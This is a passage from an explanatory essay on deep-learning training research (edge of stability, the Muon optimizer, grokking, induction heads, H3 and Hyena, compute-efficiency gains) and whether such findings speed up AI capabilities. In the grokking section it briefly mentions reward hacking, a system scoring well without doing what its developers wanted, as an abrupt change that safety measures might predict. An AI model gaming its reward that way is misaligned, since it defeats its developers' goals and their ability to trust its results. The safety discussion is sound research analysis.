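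The explanation may also be incomplete. With Adam, a large gradient shouldn't by itself cause a large step. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) describes a later analysis in which the encoder half of a Post-LN Transformer had no gradient imbalance, but training was still unstable. The proposed cause is an amplification effect, in which a small change to the weights changes the output more because Post-LN models depend more heavily on what each block adds. A fix based on this account made Post-LN models train reliably and outperform Pre-LN ones.

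Warmup didn't disappear either. Realistic training schedules still include it, and researchers now mostly explain it in terms of how sharply the loss curves.

### The edge of stability

In a valley with steep walls and a gently sloping floor, a step that is too long lands on the opposite wall, higher than it started. The steepness of the walls therefore limits the step size, even when all the useful progress is along the floor.

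The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues measure how strongly the loss curves in different directions. Researchers define sharpness as the largest eigenvalue. To see how it limits the learning rate, take a loss with a single weight:

loss = ½ax²

The curvature is a, the gradient is ax, and one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

new x = x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x

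So each step multiplies x by 1 − ηa. The weight approaches the minimum only if this factor is between −1 and 1, which for positive a means a < 2/η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, give an example with two directions, one with curvature 20 and one with curvature 1:

| Learning rate | Limit 2/η | Factor at curvature 20 | Factor at curvature 1 |
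|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 22.2 | −0.8 | 0.91 |
| 0.11 | 18.2 | −1.2 | 0.89 |

At a learning rate of 0.09, the weight in the sharp direction jumps from side to side but settles. At 0.11, each jump is 20% larger than the last, and training diverges. The gentle direction would be stable at a learning rate of 1, but both directions share the same learning rate, so the sharp direction limits it.

Textbook theory therefore recommends a learning rate low enough to keep sharpness below 2/η. But when Cohen and colleagues trained neural networks by gradient descent on the full dataset, without random batches, the sharpness rose steadily until it reached 2/η and then hovered at or just above that value for the rest of training. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. When they lowered the learning rate partway through, which raised the limit from 200 to 300,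 the sharpness immediately started to climb again and stopped at the new limit. They call this regime the edge of stability.

A cautious developer could choose a learning rate so low that the sharpness never reaches the limit, but training would be slower. In one small network, training took 3,700 steps instead of 1,000.

According to Simon and colleagues, once the weights start to oscillate across a valley in the loss, the oscillation pushes them towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down. Theorists have not yet explained why sharpness rises in the first place in realistic networks.

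In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also happens in language models, whose developers train on random batches with Adam-like optimizers. They used models with up to 787 million parameters. They paused training, replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation, removed the directions in which the loss curves downward (because there the simulation would diverge at any learning rate), and simulated further steps. In one run, the simulation was stable at the actual learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times that rate, so training was right at the edge of stability. The same was true of most runs, but not when the learning rate became very low or the batch was too small.

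People have found several uses for the finding. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024) argues that warmup works by lowering sharpness, sometimes by setting off small instabilities that push the network into flatter regions, which lets the network tolerate a higher learning rate later. *Stepping on the Edge* (2024) found that standard methods for automatically adjusting the learning rate keep it too low. It introduced a method that steers towards the edge and could beat the best constant rate in full-batch training, though developers almost never train that way.

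Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) introduced a way to track sharpness with little compute in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*. Computing sharpness exactly can take hundreds of rounds of a calculation that fast training software often doesn't support. They instead look for the lowest learning rate at which the next step would raise the loss, by doubling or halving a guess and then narrowing the range. This takes five or six evaluations of the loss. With this measure, they showed that sharpness keeps rising in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

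Kalra and colleagues also used it to choose data for fine-tuning. When they trained a model further on mathematics, mixing in more of the pretraining data kept the model closer to the region where pretraining had left it. The model did better on general knowledge when it stayed in that region, but worse on arithmetic. A safety team might want a similar warning that fine-tuning is about to disturb a model's earlier training, but the experiments covered only mathematics and general knowledge.

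This is useful for large training runs, but it falls far short of a twofold saving. Work on the edge of stability has so far affected researchers' understanding of training much more than the cost of training.

### What orthogonalizing an update does

If one sharp direction limits the learning rate for all the others, an optimizer could rescale the directions to make them more alike. Researchers call this preconditioning. Adam does a simple version by rescaling each weight separately. A fuller version would account for how every pair of weights interacts, but that is impossible for large networks. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so a table of all their pairs would have about 280 trillion entries.

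Gupta, Koren and Singer (2018) proposed a compromise in *Shampoo*. A layer's weights form a grid, so their optimizer keeps one table for the rows and one for the columns, about 34 million entries in total in this example. They proved that the method converges on convex problems, which are shaped like a single bowl, but neural networks aren't convex. They also reported that it trained deep networks considerably faster than common optimizers.

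Muon takes this idea further. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, introduced it as an optimizer for a network's hidden layers. It keeps a running average of recent gradients, as many optimizers do, and then orthogonalizes it. A small example shows what this means. Suppose the averaged gradient for a layer with two inputs and two outputs is

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Output 1** | 5 | 4 |
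| **Output 2** | 4 | 5 |

Any such matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. This one has two. The first concerns what the inputs have in common and has strength 9, and the second concerns the difference between them and has strength 1:

G = 9 × [½ ½; ½ ½] + 1 × [½ −½; −½ ½]

(Semicolons separate the rows.) Orthogonalizing sets every strength to 1 and leaves the patterns alone:

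O = [½ ½; ½ ½] + [½ −½; −½ ½] = [1 0; 0 1]

Plain gradient descent would change the weights nine times as much along the first pattern as along the second. Muon would change them equally along both. Adam, on its first step, would keep only the sign of each gradient entry and use [1 1; 1 1], which contains the first pattern at strength 2 and none of the second.

Finding the singular values of a large matrix at every step would be slow. Muon instead scales the matrix down so that no strength exceeds 1, then repeatedly applies a formula that pushes every strength towards 1. The simplest such formula turns a strength s into 1.5s − 0.5s³. In the example, it raises the weaker pattern's strength from 0.11 to 0.98 in seven rounds. Muon uses five rounds of a faster formula, which gives a rougher answer.

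The link to Shampoo is close. In matrix notation, write the gradient as G = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths and U and V hold the patterns. If Shampoo used only the latest gradient, its update would be

(GGᵀ)^(−1/4) G (GᵀG)^(−1/4) = UVᵀ

and UVᵀ is the orthogonalized gradient.

### The spectral-norm argument

There is also a more direct argument for UVᵀ. A weight update matters because it changes the layer's output. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input, so an update with a small spectral norm can't change the output much for any input. The optimizer should then choose the update O that lowers the loss fastest among those with a spectral norm of at most 1.

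For a small step, the fall in the loss is proportional to the sum of the products of matching entries in G and O. In terms of the patterns, that sum is largest when O includes each of them at full strength, which is what UVᵀ does. Three candidate updates for the example, all scaled to a spectral norm of 1, compare like this:

| Update | Matrix | Rate at which the loss falls |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalized | [1 0; 0 1] | 10 |
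| Plain gradient | G/9 | 9.1 |
| Signs only | [½ ½; ½ ½] | 9 |

The advantage is small here but grows with the number of weak patterns. With one pattern of strength 9 and a hundred of strength 1, the orthogonalized update scores 109 and the plain gradient about 20.

This reasoning is similar to muP's. Both limit how far each step can move a layer's output, and both determine how large an update should be for a matrix of a given shape. PyTorch, the standard software library for deep learning, offers three scaling rules for Muon. Jeremy Bernstein, one of Muon's authors, derived one of them from a condition on the spectral norm. The default is Jordan's original rule. The third, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lets developers reuse settings they tuned for AdamW, the common version of Adam.

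The argument gives no reason for limiting the spectral norm in particular. If the optimizer instead limits the largest change to any single weight, the same reasoning leads to the signs-only update, which is close to Adam. Since both optimizers can be derived this way, researchers have to choose between them by experiment.

### How much faster Muon is

Jordan and colleagues used the Muon optimizer to improve the speed record for training a small GPT-2 by a factor of 1.35. Moonshot then reported in 2025 that Muon was about twice as efficient as AdamW, which would be as large a gain as the one from correcting Gopher's model size.

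Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, doubted figures like this. They found that papers on new optimizers often compare them with a badly tuned AdamW or use the same settings for both optimizers, and they cite Moonshot's paper as an example of the second practice. In one widely used recipe for a model with 100 million parameters, they doubled AdamW's speed just by changing its learning rate, so a new optimizer could appear twice as fast as a badly tuned AdamW without being any better than a well-tuned one.

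They tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately, on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters and on up to eight times the data Chinchilla's rule recommends. Muon and the other optimizers that treat weights as matrices did win, but by much less, and their lead shrank as the models grew:

| Source | Setting | Speed-up over AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan and colleagues | Small GPT-2 | 1.35 |
| PyTorch | 1.5 billion parameters | about 1.25 |
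| Moonshot | Chinchilla's ratio of data to parameters | about 2 |
| Wen and colleagues | 0.1 billion parameters | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Wen and colleagues | 1.2 billion parameters, 8 times Chinchilla's ratio | about 1.1 |

Muon was the best optimizer when data were limited, but Soap and Kron did better at eight times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters. Wen and colleagues also warn against comparing optimizers before training ends, because their ranking can flip as the learning rate falls.

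Even careful comparisons give conflicting results. In another 2025 benchmark, by Semenov and colleagues, two variants of AdamW beat Muon. Wen and colleagues think batch size is the main reason for the difference. Semenov's most thoroughly tuned runs used at most 100,000 tokens per step, while Wen's used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, which favors optimizers that average out the noise.

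Later evidence suggests that the gain persists in the largest models, although extrapolating the fall from 1.4 to 1.1 would predict that it disappears. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares Muon and AdamW on models with 30 and 72 billion parameters, of which 3 and 8 billion respectively are active for each token. Muon matched or beat AdamW at the usual batch size, and it kept improving as the batches grew, while AdamW did not. Bigger batches let a developer spread a run over more chips and finish sooner. Some of Muon's benefit may therefore be shorter training time, which a compute-equivalent gain would not measure.

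Orthogonalizing also takes extra compute. *Dion* (2025) quotes a theoretical overhead of 0.5% for a model the size of the largest Llama 3, but notes that existing software repeats some of the work on several chips. NVIDIA found that switching from AdamW to Muon reduced the rate of useful arithmetic by about 2% on one large model and 4% on a smaller one. A loss of that size would noticeably reduce a 10% gain, but not a 35% gain.

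Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon, and Zhipu AI used Muon for GLM-4.5 and the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5, which suggests that both companies consider it worthwhile. I estimate a gain between 1.1 and 1.4 for a developer who had already tuned AdamW well, and more for one who hadn't.

### Credit for the gains

Muon is the best candidate in this section for a gain that began with a correct analysis. Wen and colleagues trace it from Shampoo through a mathematical theory of how to measure the size of an update. Two of the theory's developers, Bernstein and Newhouse, also helped create Muon. The theory suggested that Muon would work well, but the evidence that it does came from a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible, where entrants could try any method.

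The theory also does not settle why Muon wins. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) describes the reasons for its success as still largely unclear, and offers an account in which some facts are common in the training data and others are rare. Plain gradient descent learns the common facts first, as it favored the stronger pattern in the example above, while Muon learns both at similar speeds. The account predicts a steeper scaling law for Muon, and the paper reports language-model experiments whose results match. But under a steeper law the gain would grow with compute, whereas Wen and colleagues measured a gain that shrank as models grew.

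Even the edge of stability, the most robust finding about gradient descent, doesn't automatically hold for other optimizers. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) points out that Muon changes the direction of each update as well as its size, so researchers have to check again which signs of the edge of stability still appear. They were doing this about two years after Muon's release, when companies had already trained very large models with it.

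It is therefore still unclear why Adam and Muon beat simpler methods. Usually, someone uses a rough idea to find a faster method, developers adopt it because it works, and a better explanation follows a few years later. The explanation can still save money, as when Xiong and colleagues showed that Pre-LN models could be trained without warmup, but these savings have mostly been smaller than the gain from the method itself. For acceleration, the rough ideas are probably a bigger concern than the later explanations. They are harder to recognize as dangerous, and they can lead to faster methods even when they are wrong, as happened with batch normalization.

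## Grokking and other findings from synthetic tasks

A science AI would do much of its research on synthetic tasks, which are tasks that a program generates. Human researchers have studied such tasks for years, such as modular arithmetic and recalling a symbol from a list. Their track record is the best available evidence on how often findings from synthetic tasks carry over to large models.

### A late jump in accuracy

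Grokking is a network's late jump from memorizing its training examples to solving new ones. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported it in small Transformers trained to fill in arithmetic tables. In the best-known experiment, the table gave the results of division modulo 97. The network was trained on half of the entries and had to predict the rest. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't indicate that 5 comes after 4.

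The network fitted the training half almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. It barely improved on the other half until about step 100,000, and it took nearly a million steps to get almost everything right. Anyone who stopped the run at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorize.

The delay was so long partly because Power and colleagues left out weight decay in this run, to show how late generalization can begin. In their other experiments, networks trained with weight decay needed less than half as much data to generalize as networks trained with most of the other changes they tried.

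The delay also depends on how much of the table the network is trained on. With plenty of data, accuracy on new examples rises along with accuracy on the training examples. When the data are barely sufficient, small cuts make generalization much slower. On a task about combining permutations, removing another 1% of the table lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% of the table to 25% would multiply the time by five to eight.

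### Addition on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows what such a network learns. The researchers trained a one-layer Transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. (Nanda and Chan also took part in the debate over publishing interpretability work.)

The network adds roughly as one does on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. It places each number a at an angle wa on a circle, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It stores the cosine and sine of that angle, and then combines the two inputs with identities from school trigonometry:

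cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

From these it computes a score for every possible answer c:

score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

The right answer c scores 1, because a + b − c is then 0 or 113, both a whole number of turns, and every other answer scores less.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right answer. At k = 14, for example, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network in the main experiment used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer off by 8 scores about 1.4.

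To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the five frequencies from the network's output, and the loss fell by 70%. Removing any one of the five raised the loss a lot.

### Measuring progress before the jump

Knowing the algorithm let them follow its development during training. They defined two measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key frequencies remain in its output, and it falls as the algorithm takes shape. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples with those frequencies removed, and it rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm instead of on memorized answers. Together they divide training into three phases:

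| Phase | Training steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | The network fits the training examples without the key frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | The algorithm develops, but accuracy on new examples stays low |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorized answers fade, and accuracy on new examples jumps |

So the jump came after the network had already learned to add. Until the cleanup, memorized answers were interfering with the algorithm's output.

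The network switches from memorizing to the algorithm because weight decay penalizes large weights. Memorizing thousands of answers takes larger weights than the algorithm does, so once both fit the training data, the algorithm incurs a smaller penalty. With less weight decay the networks took much longer to grok, and without weight decay or some other form of regularization they never did.

Nanda and colleagues hoped that such measures would one day give warning of abrupt changes in larger models, such as the sudden appearance of reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Their own measures could not do this, because the team had identified the key frequencies by studying the finished network. They also wrote that they had no general way to predict when an abrupt change would come.

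The measures may not transfer to other tasks either. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers on Modular Polynomials* found that different measures track grokking in modular addition and in multiplication. Even for addition alone, changing the training settings can lead a network to learn a different algorithm, according to work reviewed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

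Forecasting has improved since then, at least for toy problems. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a theory of how the frequencies emerge from random starting weights. If someone could use it to identify the winning frequencies early, restricted loss would give advance warning. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured how quickly networks memorize and generalize, and extrapolated the trends to predict which model sizes would grok. As predicted, the range of sizes that consistently grokked narrowed as the modulus grew. For the largest moduli (193 and above), no size showed delayed generalization in all ten runs.

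### Amplifying slow gradients

One safety researcher thought there was some chance that Nanda's analysis would eventually improve capabilities, because people who understood delayed generalization might change training to speed it up. Nanda was less worried about the work than about most interpretability research, since it concerned toy models far from the frontier.

Others did try to speed it up. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, treated each weight's gradient as a signal that varies over time. They guessed that the fast-varying part of the signal leads to memorizing and the slow-varying part to generalizing. Their method keeps a running average μ of the gradients g and adds a multiple of it to the current gradient:

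μ = α × (previous μ) + (1 − α) × g

new gradient = g + λμ

Suppose α is 0.98, λ is 2, and a weight's gradient is a steady 0.1 plus a part that flips between +1 and −1 at every step. The flipping part almost cancels out of the average, while the steady part stays. The method therefore triples the slow, steady part of the gradient to 0.3 and leaves the fast, flipping part close to 1 in size.

On multiplication modulo 97, a network without the method took 39,890 steps to reach 95% accuracy on new examples. An early version of the method, which averaged the last 100 gradients, took 2,940. Adding weight decay cut that to about 790, which is the 50-fold speed-up that Lee and colleagues advertise. Each step took 2.4 times as long, so the saving in time was closer to 20-fold. (The running average in the formula needs far less memory.)

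*Grokfast* also tested its method on handwritten digits, molecules and film reviews. On the digits, the method shortened the delay 22-fold and raised accuracy from 89.8% to 91.2%. But networks don't normally grok on such data. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) had found ways to induce grokking on images, language and molecules, and the Grokfast experiments reused those setups. The film review network, for example, groks only if training begins with unusually large weights. A developer can avoid that delay by starting with ordinary weights, so the speed-ups mostly show that the method can shorten a delay created by the experimental setup.

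Lee's team did not try the method on language-model pretraining, and nobody seems to have published such a test since.

A similar idea did help with pretraining. Pagliardini, Ablin and Grangier (2024), in *The AdEMAMix Optimizer*, added a second, much slower average of past gradients to Adam. With their usual setting, half of the weight in that average falls on gradients more than about 6,900 steps old. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 101 billion tokens did about as well as one that AdamW had trained on 197 billion, which is a compute-equivalent gain of nearly two. (Wen and colleagues' warning about badly tuned AdamW baselines is a reason for some caution about the size of the gain.)

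This should not count as a success for grokking research, because Pagliardini and colleagues cite Grokfast only as related work. They wanted an optimizer that moves quickly along winding valleys in the loss while still reacting to recent gradients, and they tested the idea on a standard two-variable problem unrelated to grokking. Their optimizer also keeps its slow average of gradients separate from its fast one, whereas Grokfast feeds its average into Adam's.

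### Rounding errors

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues traced the delay to how networks turn scores into probabilities. The usual formula, softmax, raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. If two answers score 2 and 0, the first gets a probability of 88%. If the network doubles both scores, that probability rises to 98% and the loss falls, but the network's answer stays the same.

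Once a network gets every training example right, it can keep lowering its loss just by making its weights larger. Prieto and colleagues found that the gradient soon points mostly toward larger weights, which doesn't improve the network's performance on new examples. They argue that this delays generalization.

Eventually the computer's arithmetic fails as well. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number much smaller than a ten-millionth to 1 gives exactly 1. Once the right answer's score is about 17 higher than the others, their terms no longer change the total, so the loss becomes exactly zero and the part of the gradient that comes from the right answer disappears. If this happens on enough examples, the network stops learning. With 64-bit numbers, learning stopped later and the network generalized further.

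They proposed two fixes. StableMax replaces the exponential with a function that grows in a straight line for positive scores, so the terms stay closer in size. With it, networks grokked without any weight decay. The other fix removes the part of the gradient that only lengthens the weights:

new gradient = g − (θ·g / θ·θ) θ

Here θ is the list of weights, and θ·g is the sum of the products of matching entries in θ and g. For weights (3, 4) and a gradient of (−1, −1), the formula gives (−0.16, 0.12). Most of the original gradient would only have made the weights larger, and the rest changes their direction. With this fix, a Transformer learned subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps, without memorizing first.

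The account also explains weight decay's role in a new way, since weight decay pulls the weights back along the direction in which they were growing.

The tests covered modular arithmetic, a task about whether a few hidden bits add up to an even number, and 200 images of handwritten digits. None involved language models, which would probably benefit less. The problem begins when a network has fitted every training example, but a language model sees most of its text only once and its loss stays well above zero. Prieto's team also removed the delay without either fix, by giving the network each number as a random string of 14 bits instead of as its own symbol. That made memorizing harder, and accuracy on training and test examples rose together.

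### Does pretraining involve grokking?

The strongest evidence for a practical benefit comes from *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which trained 162-million-parameter language models on 40 billion tokens and tested whether they could copy. Each test contained 50 strings of random tokens followed by the beginning of one of them, and the model had to supply the rest of that string. The training loss leveled off after about 5 billion tokens, but copying stayed poor until 10 billion and then improved suddenly at 15 billion.

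Since regularization helps with grokking, Lv and colleagues tried two forms of it. Switching off a random 10% of the attention connections during training made the jump come after 10 billion training tokens instead of 15 billion, though accuracy then fluctuated more. Weight decay raised the final accuracy, but most developers already use it. Both gains were in one ability, and the team did not show that the models became better overall.

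A developer could also use the team's finding that models trained with batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128 all learned to copy after about 38,000 steps. The model with the smallest batches therefore needed a quarter as many tokens as the one with the largest.

Researchers disagree about whether this counts as grokking. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten versions of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters, saved at different points in its training. They found that benchmark scores kept rising after the loss on related training texts had settled, though the timing varied by subject. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that Li's team fine-tuned each version before testing it, so pretraining alone may not explain the delays.

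Muckatira's team used grammar instead. Their models, with up to 130 million parameters, had to prefer a correct sentence to an almost identical incorrect one. The team separately scored the pairs whose key phrase appeared word for word in the training text. For five kinds of grammar, the models reached 80% accuracy on these pairs earlier than on the rest. However, the team had selected kinds of grammar in which a delay could be measured, and dropped a sixth that showed none. Phrases from the training text probably also contain more common words, which could make them easier. Delays like this may therefore occur in pretraining, but they look much milder than the thousandfold delay in modular division.

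### Induction heads

Transformers copy text mainly through induction heads, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Anthropic, 2022) describes. Attention heads are units that move information between tokens, and an induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern already present in the text. If a story mentions "Priya Raman" and later "Priya" again, the head raises the probability that "Raman" comes next.

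This takes two steps, in different layers:

1. A head in an early layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Raman" now also records that "Priya" came before it.
2. At the second "Priya", the induction head gives most weight to the position with a matching record and copies the token there, which is "Raman".

Induction heads matter because they contribute to in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. The Anthropic researchers thought this ability was especially relevant to safety because it makes a model's behavior after a long prompt harder to predict.

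### H3 and Hyena

Other researchers used the finding to design a competitor to attention. Attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. A state space model instead updates a fixed-size summary at every token, and its computation in training grows only slightly faster than the length. If a text grows from 2,048 to 65,536 tokens, computation grows about 1,000-fold for attention and about 47-fold for a state space model. But state space models were worse than attention at predicting text.

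To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, took two synthetic tasks from the research on induction heads. In one, a special marker appears in a string of symbols and again at the end, and the model has to give the symbol that followed it the first time. In the other, associative recall, the model sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and has to answer "2". Two earlier state space designs did badly, so the team built a new layer, H3, to pass both tests:

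| Two-layer model | Marker task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D (earlier design) | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces (earlier design) | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

H3 combines two state space models. The first holds the last few tokens, and the second can hold a token for the rest of the text. Multiplying their signals lets the layer store "2" only when "a" came just before it, and output it only when "a" appears again.

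The team then trained models with about 125 million parameters on 50 billion tokens of web text. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better:

| Model | No attention | Two attention layers | Full Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 | |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 | |
| Transformer | | | 20.6 |

In models without attention, passing the synthetic tests was associated with a large improvement on real text. But with two attention layers, the earlier design did almost as well as H3, presumably because those layers could perform the recall. So the induction-head tasks contributed little to the most striking result, that a mostly attention-free model beat a Transformer. Fu and colleagues then trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters, which had lower perplexity than Transformers of the same size and generated text 2.4 times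 faster.

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) generalized the design and removed attention. The paper also took its test tasks from interpretability research and made them harder with more symbols and longer sequences. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a Transformer's perplexity with 20% less compute, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.25. Its layers ran twice as fast as well-optimized attention on sequences of 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast on 64,000. The language models tested all had fewer than a billion parameters.

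The two papers alarmed some safety researchers. One wrote on a forum that the danger that interpretability would advance capabilities had been mostly theoretical until H3, and was now real. Lawrence Chan replied that other authors had credited interpretability for advances before, but as far as Chan knew, none of those advances had contributed to the best models or lasted as models grew. Chan didn't find this entirely reassuring, because a single success could have a very large effect.

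### What lasted

Chan was largely right about H3 itself. The survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) reports that a newer approach, called selectivity, replaced H3's central mechanism within about a year. H3 applies the same update at every token and relies on multiplication to respond to content. With selectivity, the update depends on the token. Mamba is the best-known model that uses this approach.

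But later models kept some of this work. The survey describes H3's fast software for graphics chips as a direct ancestor of the software that later state space models use. Mamba kept a short memory of the last few tokens and a multiplication step, and its designers again used synthetic copying and induction tasks to guide their choices. Developers also still combine a few attention layers with many layers that need less compute. In AI21's Jamba, released in 2024, one layer in eight uses attention and the others use Mamba. Interpretability doesn't deserve credit for that combination, since researchers had already combined Gated State Spaces with attention.

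Zeyuan Allen-Zhu's 2025 work on Canon layers relies much more heavily on synthetic tasks. Allen-Zhu argued that when academics compare architectures on real text, with perhaps 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, random variation hides most of the differences, and so pretrained models on synthetic tasks that each isolate one skill, such as reasoning through many steps or storing facts. This led to the Canon layer, which adds to each token's representation a weighted sum of the representations of the tokens just before it. On the synthetic tasks, it roughly doubled the number of reasoning steps that a Transformer could handle. In pretraining on real text at academic scale, which is still far below the scale of frontier models, it brought a simple alternative to attention up to about the level of Mamba2, Mamba's successor.

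Results from synthetic tasks seem to carry over best when the tasks test something that language models need. A model that can't recall which number followed "a" earlier in its input will also have trouble with names in a story, so researchers could use recall tests to reject bad designs with little compute. Grokking experiments mostly study a delay in generalization that researchers create by using little data, repeating it thousands of times and choosing an input format that is easy to memorize. Ordinary pretraining runs may not have this delay, so methods that remove it may not help them.

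Recall tests need only random symbols and very little compute, since a two-layer network is enough to reveal a weak design. A science AI could use them to try thousands of new layer designs without any human-written text, and the best ones would be worth testing on language models.

### Warning and acceleration

For safety, the most useful result of this research would be a measure that predicts abrupt changes in a model's abilities. It would also help developers who want those changes to happen sooner.

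Restricted loss currently requires the finished network, so it is of little use to safety teams or developers. A version without that requirement would have started to fall about 8,000 steps before accuracy jumped in Nanda's experiment. A safety team could use that time to prepare tests or pause the run. A developer could use the measure to compare ten values of weight decay, pausing each run at step 3,000 and continuing only the one in which the measure was falling fastest. The other nine runs would end 11,000 steps early, reducing the total from 140,000 steps to 41,000. The same improvement would make the measure useful for both warning and tuning, which is a problem for any filter that tries to release one use without the other.

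Researchers already present their measures as tools for developers. Li and colleagues studied OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. They found that the routes for different texts became more alike as the model generalized. They suggest that developers track this similarity, which takes almost no extra compute, instead of fine-tuning and testing each saved version. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that developers could change the mix of training data when they see an ability start to generalize.

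A measure can also become part of the training objective. In experiments with two-layer versions of GPT-2, *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) added a loss term that penalized copying, as measured on synthetic repeated sequences. A safety researcher might use a similar term to hold back an unwanted ability, but reversing its sign would reward that ability instead.

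A result that only predicts how training will go can still show a developer what to change. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studied a simplified Transformer on a minimal task and showed that the time an induction head takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length. If the same rule held in ordinary pretraining, a model trained on contexts of 256 tokens would form induction heads in a sixteenth of the time it would need with 1,024. A safety team could use the rule to decide when to start testing for in-context learning, but it could also give a developer a reason to begin training on short texts.

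## How large the gains were and whether they would have come anyway

Most of the compute-equivalent gains in the four cases are between 1.1 and 3. Whether that is a lot depends on how quickly training was becoming more efficient overall. A statistical analysis of hundreds of language models estimated that developers in 2023 needed about 22,000 times less compute than developers in 2012 to reach the same performance. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which changes produced that reduction.

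### Small changes

They trained a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same loss:

| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing before each block | Normalizing after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
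| SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05 |

(SwiGLU and GeLU are nonlinear steps inside each block. RMSNorm is layer normalization without subtracting the mean.)

Each of these gains is less than a factor of 2, and they overlap. When the team reverted four of the components together, the network needed only 1.33 times as much compute, while multiplying the separate gains predicts 3.55 times. (Comparing single training curves instead of fitted ones gives 2.7.) Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in a Model T. So the gain a paper reports for one method tends to overstate how much that method added to the field's total.

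All the changes they tested, including the move from LSTMs to Transformers, gave a combined factor of 7.9 at this scale. They then multiplied this by other researchers' estimates for three things they hadn't tested: 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, about 3 for better datasets and about 1.6 for better tokenizers. The 
total is about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Gains that grow with compute

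Their explanation is that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, as it had in their own small experiments. They extended the fitted curves to the compute budgets of 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
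| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

(The shares are logarithmic because the gains multiply.) Their total falls short of the 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5. They think better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in the extrapolation could explain the difference.

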